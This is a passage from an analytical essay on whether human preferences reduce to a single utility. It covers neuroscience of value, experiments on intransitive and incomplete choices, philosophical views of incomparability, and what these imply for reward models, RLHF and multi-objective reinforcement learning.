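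Experiments on monkeys provide more direct evidence. When monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, respond to how much the chosen juice is worth to the monkey, whichever juice it is. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's group reported in 2020 that electrically stimulating this area can shift monkeys' choices, so these neurons probably help make the decision rather than only register one made elsewhere.

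In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the view that the brain computes a value for each option. They argue that activity that rises with value could reflect something that goes along with value, such as attention or readiness to act, and that an animal can learn what to do without working out what each option is worth. A man who has learned to order stew when he is with colleagues could do so without comparing the stew's value with the burger's. Also, even the smallest spot that a brain scanner can distinguish contains many neurons, so food and money could excite different neurons in the same spot. For the same reason, we can't infer much from the finding in *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* that taste, health and overall value activate overlapping regions.

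Hunt, Dolan and Behrens (2014), in *Hierarchical competitions subserving multi-attribute choice*, question the usual assumption that the brain merges an option's attributes into one value before choosing. It might instead compare the two foods on taste, compare them on health, and then combine the results. For a weighted sum, the order makes no difference:

(wT × T1 + wH × H1) − (wT × T2 + wH × H2) = wT × (T1 − T2) + wH × (H1 − H2)

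T1 and H1 are the first food's taste and health scores, and T2 and H2 are the second's. The procedure on the left gives each food an overall value, and the one on the right reaches the same choice without doing so. The choices can differ if a person distorts the comparisons, for instance by ignoring small differences in health.

The dispute about the brain matters less for the three views of preference than it seems to, because someone with no common scale for whole options could still choose exactly as the fixed-weight view predicts, and someone with a common scale could use different weights every day. There is good evidence that parts of the brain carry a signal related to the value of many different things, but weaker evidence that people choose by calculating an overall value for each option and comparing them.

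### Separate needs in one agent

Even if people end up with one value for each action, they might have learned about their needs separately. Zack Dulberg and colleagues explored this in 2023 with simulated agents that moved around a grid and had to keep several internal resources, comparable to food and water, near their ideal levels. One kind of agent had a single network that learned from one reward covering every need. The other had a separate module for each need, which learned only from that need's resource and scored every possible move. The agent then made the move with the highest total score.

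Suppose the food module gives 5 points to going left and 1 to going right, while the water module gives 0 and 3. The totals are 5 for left and 4 for right, so the agent goes left. If the agent then gets thirstier and the water module's score for going right rises to 6, the total for right becomes 7 and the agent goes right, even though the food module's scores haven't changed.

The agents with separate modules learned to keep their resources in balance more effectively and coped better when the environment changed. They also explored more without being forced to, because they went to places they would otherwise have ignored as each need became urgent in turn.

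This shows that keeping objectives separate can be useful, which answers the objection that a divided mind would be pointless, but it isn't evidence that human minds work this way. The simulation also challenges scalar utility less than it first appears to, because the agent adds up the modules' scores before it moves, so each possible move has a single total score at any given moment. The separate objectives affect how the agent learns and how its choices change as its needs change.

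### What one choice can't show

The context-dependent view fits these experiments best of the three, though not by much. People seem to evaluate taste and health separately, and the influence of each depends on both attention and timing. Fixed weights can explain the effects of timing, since the man in the example switched from stew to burger while his weights stayed the same. The separation that Maier and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the weights can change independently of timing. In another study by Hare and others, people preferred healthier foods when asked to consider healthiness. They presumably already knew that crisps are unhealthy, so the request probably changed the weight they gave to health more than their beliefs about the food.

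The experiments provide little evidence about the view that preferences are incomplete, because participants nearly always have to choose. In the accumulation model, if taste and health favored opposite options equally strongly, noise would eventually push the total to one of the limits. A person who had no ranking of burger and stew would also pick one if he had to, perhaps slowly and almost at random. We couldn't tell from that choice alone whether he found the two lunches equally good or impossible to compare.

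A single final choice doesn't prove that a single utility produced it, since a person can eat only one lunch however many evaluations went into choosing it. Suppose three men each choose stew over a burger. The first gives each meal an overall value and picks the higher one. The second compares the meals on taste and then on health. The third follows a rule about what to eat in front of colleagues. A utility function that ranks stew above burgers fits all three choices equally well. The men might choose differently if they were hungrier, in more of a hurry or eating alone, and only choices across such situations could show whether one utility function describes any of them.

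## Circular choices and options that people cannot rank

A single utility could not describe a person's preferences if their choices formed a cycle, or if they neither preferred one of two options nor found them equally good. The manager who switched between women and men produced a cycle because gender counted differently in different comparisons. People can also produce a cycle by applying the same criteria in the same way every time.

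### Three criteria and three partners

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences are what we should expect from people who judge by many criteria. He had 62 college students choose, two at a time, between three imaginary marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
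| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A student compares three potential partners, x, y and z. From best to worst, the order is x, y, z for intelligence; y, z, x for looks; and z, x, y for wealth. If the student picks whichever of two partners is better on most criteria, they will choose x over y, y over z and z over x.

As a group, the students chose x over y by 39 to 23, y over z by 57 to 5, and z over x by 33 to 29. As with the 1979 film experiment, a group result doesn't show that anyone in the group was inconsistent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe May's evidence as only a group result. But 17 of the students (27%) also had the cycle in their own choices, all in the direction that the criteria predict.

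But each student saw each pair only once, so some of the 17 cycles may be mistakes. The most common consistent ranking was xyz, with 21 students, and one mistaken choice between x and z would turn it into the same cycle. In a more recent experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between potential partners. Four models that assume a ranking explained their choices better overall than four that allow cycles.

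### Ignoring small differences

Preferences can be circular with only two criteria if people ignore small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cat have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers Ann to Bea and Bea to Cat because of their experience, but prefers Cat to Ann because of her higher IQ.

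Tversky tested whether people choose like this between gambles. His five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e), with the probability rising by 1/24 at each step. Students saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook.

He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who had shown signs of the expected pattern. Over five weeks, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student chose a over b on 75% of trials, b over c on 85%, c over d on 80% and d over e on 85%, usually favouring the larger payoff. But between a and e, the student chose e, which had better odds, 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, the condition that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over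 z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants based on profiles of their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and designed each student's profiles around the size of difference that the student seemed to ignore. Of the sets of three applicants, 30.7% produced a cycle, close to the 30.2% he expected if students ignored small differences in ability and well above the 19.9% he expected if they didn't violate weak stochastic transitivity. However, his instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, so they came close to telling students which rule to use.

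A person's choices can form a cycle even if she considers every attribute. Suppose she compares two gambles on payoff and odds, gives each advantage some points and picks the gamble with more points. A payoff advantage gets 1.5 points for one step and 3 for two, while an odds advantage gets 1 point for one step and 4 for two. Gamble a has a payoff one step better than b's, and b's is one step better than c's, but the odds improve by one step from a to b and again from b to c. She then prefers a to b and b to c by 1.5 points to 1, but c to a by 4 points to 3. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure is sure to avoid cycles only if the points are proportional to the advantages, in which case it leads to the same choices as adding up a score for each option.

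Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simple version of this model to Tversky's gambling data and several replications. It described most people's choices very well, including those of many people whose choices formed predictable cycles. Many of the people without cycles seemed to consider only one attribute, for example by always choosing the gamble with the better odds. Choices that fit a ranking are therefore poor evidence that someone has weighed several objectives.

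### Rankings that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most data of this kind are consistent with people having a ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. In their example, a student's adviser picks a place to meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she has three rankings, which form the same pattern as May's three criteria.

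Changing rankings can't produce just any set of choices, however. If someone's ranking puts x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and x is above z whenever both hold. In general, where P is the probability of each choice:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Regenwetter and colleagues call this the *triangle inequality* and test it in place of weak stochastic transitivity. For Tversky's student, it requires gamble a to rank above gamble e at least 25% of the time, or in five of 20 choices. The student chose a three times (15%). That shortfall could easily be due to chance, and the full test gives p = .34 for this student. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them.

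Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, one of which offered prizes such as film rentals instead of money. Only one student significantly violated the inequalities, in two of the sets. *Risky decision making* lists two other attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

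But the test can miss real cycles. Suppose someone always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but picks the wrong option 35% of the time. The sum is then 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.95, and the person passes. People with one fixed ranking can also fail the test. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person always ranks x first, y second and z third, but makes mistakes on 5% of choices between x and y or y and z, and on 25% of choices between x and z. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so the person fails.

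Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right that people don't violate transitivity, the fixed-weight view still has a problem. A person whose ranking of the same gambles changes from one minute to the next has no single utility function for them, which is roughly what the context-dependent view predicts. The adviser's rankings, by contrast, change for a reason we can identify. If the outcomes are long and short walks, she has one objective and a stable utility function.

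### Using speed to find true cycles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate cycles from noise by using how long people take to choose. People tend to choose slowly when they find two options almost equally good, and this is also when they make most mistakes. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be errors. Suppose someone makes the same choice 20 times:

| Time limit | Choices of x so far | Choices of y so far |
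| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 seconds | 9 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 12 | 5 |
| 3 seconds | 13 | 7 |

x is ahead at every time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, in this case, the person must prefer x on average, whatever form the noise takes, as long as it averages out to zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If y had been ahead after one second, they would draw no conclusion, even though the person chose x more often overall.

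They count a cycle as real only if every preference in it passes this test. Rankings that change from moment to moment can't explain such a cycle. If the strength of a person's preference at each moment is the difference between two options' utilities, then its average strength is the difference between their average utilities. Each option has a single average utility, so preferences based on these averages can't form a cycle.

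The team applied the test to two older experiments with gambles. In the larger one, 60 people made 960 choices each. The method could establish every preference in about 21% of the possible cycles, and an average of 19.2% of those were truly circular. In the smaller one, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The method could establish every preference in about 54% of the possible cycles, and an average of 13.8% of those were truly circular.

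In most of the circular preferences, people accepted small trade-offs one at a time but not all at once. One person in the scanner usually chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450. But on 60% of trials, this person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400. This reverses the pattern that Tversky found, since the person chose the better odds when the gambles were close together and the larger payoff when they were furthest apart.

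Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which is too strong. Their proof assumes that we know how often and how fast a person would choose each option in the long run, but the scanner experiment had only 20 choices per pair. Someone with no preference who chose by flipping a coin, at speeds unrelated to the result, would pass the test for preferring one option or the other about 35% of the time. The 60% in the example is only 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often a quarter of the time.

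Chance probably doesn't fully explain the cycles, though. Cycles that came from near-ties should include slow choices, but 54% of the cycles in people's majority choices in the larger experiment, and 90% in the smaller, contained only pairs that the person decided faster than usual.

The assumption about speed may also fail for some kinds of choice. In the food experiments, taste began to influence people before health did, so someone could quickly choose a burger because health had not yet affected the choice, rather than because they strongly preferred burgers. People may likewise look at the payoff first when choosing between gambles. Treating quick choices as the most reliable would then favour whichever attribute people notice first.

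### Cycles with a single objective

A person can have a cycle with only one objective. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lottery A pays more than lottery B in five of the nine possible combinations of outcomes. B pays more than lottery C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Someone who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay more therefore has circular preferences, even though she cares only about money.

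In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that allows for mistakes and changing preferences. He still found cycles in 7 of 22 people at least part of the time, but these cycles didn't fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation.

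How researchers display the options also affects how often people's choices form cycles. In the three experiments of *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), some people had cycles even by the standards that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but they had far fewer when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. This suggests that many cycles come from comparing options one attribute at a time. The result is also hard to explain if people give each attribute a fixed weight, because rearranging the information on a screen shouldn't change how much they care about each attribute.

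Some cycles may come from people who had no preference but had to choose. Suppose someone has no ranking of three options and picks at random from each pair. There are eight equally likely sets of answers, and two of them are cycles, so this person's choices will be circular a quarter of the time.

### A set of utilities instead of one

Economists can describe a person with gaps in their ranking by using several utility functions at once. In a *multi-utility representation*:

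x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in the set.

If x is better by one utility and y by another, the person has no ranking of the two. Such a preference is still transitive, because if x is at least as good as y by every utility, and y is at least as good as z by every utility, then x is at least as good as z by every utility. The tenant who preferred a flat only if it was at least as good on every criterion followed this rule. If May's students had done the same, they couldn't have ranked any two of the three partners.

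Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs and cares about pay and meaning, which serve as the two utilities:

| Job | Pay | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| A+ | 11 | 2 |

She prefers A+ to A, because it pays more and is just as meaningful. She can't rank A against B, because A pays more and B is more meaningful. She can't rank A+ against B either, for the same reason. This shows that she doesn't find A and B equally good, because if she did, she would prefer A+ to B. This is the *small-improvement test*, the same idea as taking £5 off the rent of one of the tenant's two flats.

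The test depends on how small the improvement is. Suppose the woman adds up pay and meaning instead of keeping them apart, but has no exact weights. Any weight on pay between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable to her, and the rest goes to meaning. A beats B if the weight on pay is more than 0.5, and A+ beats B if it is more than about 0.47. Both thresholds fall within her range, so she still can't rank either pair. She would choose A only if it paid at least 20.7, and would definitely turn it down only if it paid less than about 5.4.

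Now suppose she has narrowed the weight on pay to between 0.48 and 0.52. She still can't rank A against B, but every weight in this range favours A+ over B. A researcher who tried only this improvement would wrongly conclude that A and B were equal. A smaller raise, from 10 to 10.1, would have shown that she couldn't rank them.

The utilities in the set don't have to match anything the person cares about. For any finite list of options and any transitive preference that treats each option as at least as good as itself, we can build a set mechanically. For each option z, we define a utility that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to all the others. If x is at least as good as y, every utility that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, so x never scores lower than y. If x is not at least as good as y, the utility defined for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. A multi-utility representation therefore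 shows that one number per option isn't enough, but it doesn't identify the person's objectives.

### Indifferent, undecided or unable to compare

Researchers have to offer an alternative to choosing to find gaps in people's rankings. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) had people choose between a bet with unknown odds and a series of bets with known odds that improved in steps, or leave the choice to a random device. Someone with a complete ranking should be indifferent between the two bets at no more than one step, for example when the known chance of winning is 45%, but about half of the participants used the device at several steps.

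This works like a repeated small-improvement test. If someone leaves the choice to chance at every step from 35% to 55%, an improvement of 20 percentage points hasn't been enough to settle the choice. But they might simply like randomising, perhaps because it spreads the risk between a bet they understand and one they don't.

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) found evidence that people randomise on purpose. They told participants in advance that they would ask the same question three times in a row, and 71% still changed their answer at least once. Participants had no time to forget the question or learn anything new, so ordinary explanations of inconsistency don't fit well. In another part of the experiment, 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a coin decide for them, which an indifferent person would have no reason to do.

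Having several objectives could explain why someone would pay to randomise. The woman with two job offers might judge each option by whichever of pay and meaning comes out worse. Jobs A and B then both score 2. A coin toss between them gives an average of 6 for pay and 6 for meaning. If she judges the toss by these averages, it scores 6, so she prefers it to either job. Her ranking is complete, even though it comes from two utilities. Choosing to randomise therefore does not by itself show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

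Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people more directly about gaps in their preferences. Participants ranked gambles and could indicate when they had no ranking. They were paid according to preferences estimated from their answers, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. About 40% of participants reported gaps, but not often. They reported about as many when they knew the odds as when they didn't, so the gaps seem to come mainly from uncertain tastes rather than uncertain odds. Participants were less consistent when they had to choose. Judging by indirect signs such as this inconsistency, as many as 98% had some gaps, but that figure is hard to interpret because ordinary mistakes also make people inconsistent.

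Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) compared people who had to choose between real goods with people who could pay a small fee to put off the decision. Those who could wait were more consistent in the choices they did make. We would expect this if forced choices make people pick arbitrarily between goods they can't rank. But we would also expect it if everyone had a complete ranking and made most of their mistakes when choosing between goods they value almost equally, because people who can skip those choices will make fewer mistakes.

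Charging people to postpone a choice helps to rule out indifference, since someone who values two goods equally should take either and keep the money. But someone who pays to wait may still be undecided and expect to work out her preference by tomorrow.

### Four ways to understand a gap

Philosophers also disagree about what it means when a small improvement doesn't settle a choice. They mostly ask whether one option is better than another, rather than whether someone prefers it, but their answers also apply to the woman's choice between jobs.

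Joseph Raz holds that such options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither job is better and they aren't equally good. Her reasons make both choices acceptable, and she has to pick one without a reason that favours it over the other.

Ruth Chang thinks the jobs can be compared but are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She would start with a job clearly worse than A, such as one that pays 2 and has a meaning of 3, and raise its meaning in small steps until it becomes job B. She finds it implausible that one small step on a single scale could make two comparable jobs incomparable. If no step can, then A and B are comparable, and since the small-improvement test rules out the three usual relations, they must be related in a fourth way.

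This argument resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. The multi-utility representation also shows how a small step could matter. With weights on pay between 0.3 and 0.7, job A beats the other job until the other job's meaning reaches about 5.4, and above that the two can't be ranked. Chang could reply that the model leaves out parity by design, because it treats any disagreement between utilities as a failure to compare.

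John Broome suggests that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. On this view, each weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. Some of these weights make A better and others make B better, so neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is definitely true. But every weight except exactly 0.5 makes one of the jobs better, whereas Raz would deny that either is. The same set of utilities can therefore represent both views.

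On the last reading, one job is better or the two are equal, and the woman *doesn't know* which. Suppose the correct weight on pay for her is 0.45. A then scores 5.6, A+ 6.05 and B 6.4, so B is best. She can't tell that it is, and a small raise at A doesn't help her find out. The small-improvement argument assumes that B isn't better than A, but someone who holds this view would say that her hesitation doesn't justify that assumption.

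Researchers should be able to test for ignorance. If the woman has a ranking she doesn't know, the range of salaries at which she can't decide should shrink when she thinks longer, talks to people who have done both jobs or tries each for a month. She should also be willing to pay for such a trial. Nielsen and Rigotti's results make it unlikely that people failed to rank the gambles because they didn't know the odds, but people may still not know their own tastes. To check that, researchers would have to measure which options the same person can't rank before and after she has tried them.

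If a gap remains after all this, how clearly the person can locate its edges might be some evidence of whether vagueness causes it. On Broome's view, the woman should find it unclear where the gap begins, and might call a salary of 20 "probably enough" one day and "not quite enough" the next. A person who confidently and consistently said that no salary below 20.7 was enough would fit incomparability or parity better. This evidence would still be weak, because people can also be unsure about a sharp boundary.

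It is much harder to tell incomparability from parity. On either view, the woman may take either job, and a small raise at A won't settle the choice but a large one will. Researchers would have to ask her how she thinks the two jobs compare. If she says they are about as good as each other in very different ways, that is some evidence for parity, while a refusal to compare them at all would favour incomparability.

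## What a preference model gains and loses by having several objectives

Engineers who want software to act on people's preferences have to decide what form those preferences take before they collect any data. If some people have circular preferences or can't rank every pair of options, a model with one number per option will misdescribe them. A more flexible model may mistake their slips for preferences. There are three main designs:

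- *One number per option*. The model learns a score for each option and predicts that people will usually choose the higher score.
- *A vector of values*. The model keeps a separate score for each objective, such as taste and health, and someone chooses the weights later.
- *A model of pairs*. The model takes two options and predicts which one the person will choose, without scoring either on its own. It can therefore represent a cycle.

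### Learning one number from comparisons

The usual way to learn a single score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give its formula for the probability that someone chooses a over b:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u is an option's score and e is about 2.718. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If a burger scores 1 and lentil stew scores 0, the model predicts that the man will choose the burger 73% of the time. With a difference of 2, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the man chose the burger in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

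Developers use the same formula to train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The formula treats all inconsistency as noise. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores are then equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, single scores always form a ranking, so the model can't do better.

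### When the comparisons follow different objectives

The man might compare lunches by taste on some days and by health on others, without anyone recording which he used. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. They proved that if people compare every pair equally often, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of being chosen over each of the others.

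Suppose the man ranks the meals by taste 60% of the time, with the burger first, then the stew, then a dry lentil loaf. The other 40% of the time he ranks them by health, with the stew first, then the loaf, then the burger.

| Option | Beats burger | Beats stew | Beats loaf | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burger | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Stew | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Loaf | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

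The model gives the stew the highest score, although he chooses the burger over the stew 60% of the time. The burger would have scored highest if nobody had asked him about the loaf, even though he would never order the loaf when stew is available. The loaf is worse than the stew in both respects.

The Borda count also does not account for how much better one option is than another. If the burger is slightly tastier and the stew is far healthier, a model trained only on comparisons between those two lunches still scores the burger higher, because it wins more often.

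Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part of the dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot responses, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. The method learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that explains how to do something dangerous gets a wide range because it is helpful but harmful. When the researchers lowered the scores of responses with wide ranges, the model became much less likely to prefer responses that comply with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. However, the two objectives came from the raters' instructions, so the result doesn't show that any rater felt a conflict between them.

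### Fixed weights and balance

Models with several objectives often combine them in a weighted sum, which rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose three lunches have scores for taste and health of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If taste has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, the lunches' totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4), even though neither of the other lunches beats it on both objectives and someone who wants a balanced lunch would prefer it.

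A single number can still represent this person's preference. If we score each lunch by the worse of its two values, the scores are 0, 0 and 4. If we add the square roots of the values, the scores are 3.2, 3.2 and 4. Both rules are scalar utilities, so the example rules out fixed linear weights but not scalar utilities in general. A Bradley-Terry model could learn the preference for (4, 4) from comparisons because its formula doesn't require the score to be a weighted sum.

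Weighted sums also do better when only averages matter. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *MAP* for language models, which choose their responses partly at random. If developers can reach a combination of average scores by training on any reward, they can also reach it by training on a weighted sum of the separate rewards. In the paper's method, users set a target for each value, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and an algorithm works out the weights or finds that the targets cannot be reached.

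But the man who tosses a coin still eats only one lunch, either (10, 0) or (0, 10). If he wants each lunch to be balanced and scores it by adding the square roots of its two numbers, the toss is worth 3.2 and the (4, 4) lunch is worth 4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) draws the same distinction for a traveller, who may want to balance cost, time and comfort on average over many journeys or within each one. Wang's result applies only to balance on average.

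### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, software receives a reward after each action and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that one Markov reward can replace a rule for combining several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, it can't replace a rule that judges behaviour by the objective on which it does worst, or one that puts health strictly first and uses taste to break ties.

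Suppose a meal-planning app can add either one point of taste or one point of health with each meal, and its user wants to maximize the smaller of the two totals.

| Totals so far (taste, health) | Gain from a tasty meal | Gain from a healthy meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 0 |

A reward that depends only on the latest meal can't give a healthy meal 1 at one time and 0 at another, but a reward that also depends on the totals can. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a general way to construct such a reward. If someone's preferences between whole histories fit a utility function, the change in utility at each step can serve as the reward, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. In this example, then, a single number is enough as long as the reward can take past meals into account.

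Skalse and Abate's result also depends on requiring the reward to rank every *policy* (every way of behaving) in the right order. If the reward only has to put the best policy first, a suitable one exists for any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. They prefer the stricter requirement because software rarely finds the best policy in a complicated world, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

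A task with a single objective can still lack a Markov reward, so we can't infer several objectives from the lack of one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that such tasks exist, and Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its examples. An agent moves between two rooms and should take action 1 in one room and action 2 in the other, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which room. A Markov reward can make both options equally good only by making the agent indifferent between the actions in each room, and then taking the same action in both rooms is just as good.

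### The dispute over a single reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward. For example, the single goal of minimising hunger requires a squirrel in a forest to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

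Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the general case is any number of rewards, and a single reward is the special case. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. But they object on mathematical grounds that weighted sums can't select some of the best compromises, such as the (4, 4) lunch, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. The first objection is right only about weighted sums. The second holds when both objectives can vary continuously, but not for a finite list of options such as the cinema-goer's seats.

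Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and much else. They accept that the brain may have something like a common currency for these, but argue that their relative values change with the situation, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is a good argument against fixed weights but not against a single reward, which can depend on how hungry the animal is. Zack Dulberg's simulated agents, for example, combined their separate needs into one score for each move.

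The practical case for several objectives is stronger. Vamplew and colleagues point out that designers rarely specify the right trade-off at the first attempt, and that an agent with a separate value for each objective can adopt new priorities almost at once instead of relearning from scratch. Hayes and colleagues add that separate values make decisions easier to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has a single score, it can report only that swerving would have reduced the score by 3.451. Separate scores would let it report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then disagree with that estimate or with the priority given to the dog.

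None of this directly settles what form human preferences take. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from. In a footnote, they distinguish it from the *reward hypothesis*, which is the claim relevant to preferences. It holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward.

### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. A Markov reward can represent someone's preferences between histories, including gambles between them, if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Completeness and transitivity are the first two. The others are:

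- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience. It can weaken the preference but can't reverse it.

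Each kind of conflict breaks a different condition, and one breaks none.

| Person | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- |
| A manager who prefers women to men with the same degree, but men when the degrees differ | Transitivity |
| A woman who can't rank two jobs, even after a small raise at one of them | Completeness |
| A woman who finds two jobs equally good but would rather toss a coin than pick either | Independence |
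| A man who won't accept any risk of eating pork, however small, for a tastier meal | Continuity |
| A diner who wants something healthy after a tasty meal and something tasty after a healthy one | Temporal γ-indifference |
| A man whose sorting times favour burgers but who always chooses stew | None |

The evidence that real people break these conditions varies. Some people's choices form cycles that are hard to explain by chance, and others report gaps in their rankings or pay for a coin toss. The man who avoids pork and the diner are only illustrations. The last row matters most for implicit attitudes, because even a large and lasting difference between an indirect measure and a self-report breaks none of the five conditions.

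*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who expresses a goal as a reward has already ruled out goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Designers can also violate the independence and continuity conditions by accident, for example with a rule such as "go as fast as possible while keeping the average risk below a limit", which violates both.

In response to the evidence on human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from how they behave in pursuing it. A person who makes circular choices may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This distinction protects the reward hypothesis from most experiments on choice, but it also means that consistent choices no longer support the hypothesis.

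### Conflict between people and within one person

Many results that researchers cite against a single reward involve disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students on low incomes. The reward model therefore gives that information low scores, which harms the poorer students who depend on it. This could happen even if every user had a complete and stable ranking.

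*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that an average of many people's preferences may be cyclic even when each person's preferences are transitive. Suppose three tenants compare the flats P, Q and R, which gave one tenant a cycle earlier. One cares only about rent, one only about the commute and one only about daylight. The majority's preferences form the same cycle. No single reward can reproduce it, although each tenant has an ordinary utility function.

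Skalse and Abate note that their theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group. A theorem can therefore apply to either several people or several criteria in one person's mind. But comparisons pooled from many raters can fail to fit a single score even when each rater is consistent, so they don't show that any one person has several objectives.

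Conflicts between people and conflicts within a person also need different remedies. Giving each user a separate model removes the first kind but not the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences to move a shared model toward what they want. This is a serious problem for a group, but hardly one for someone training a model for personal use.

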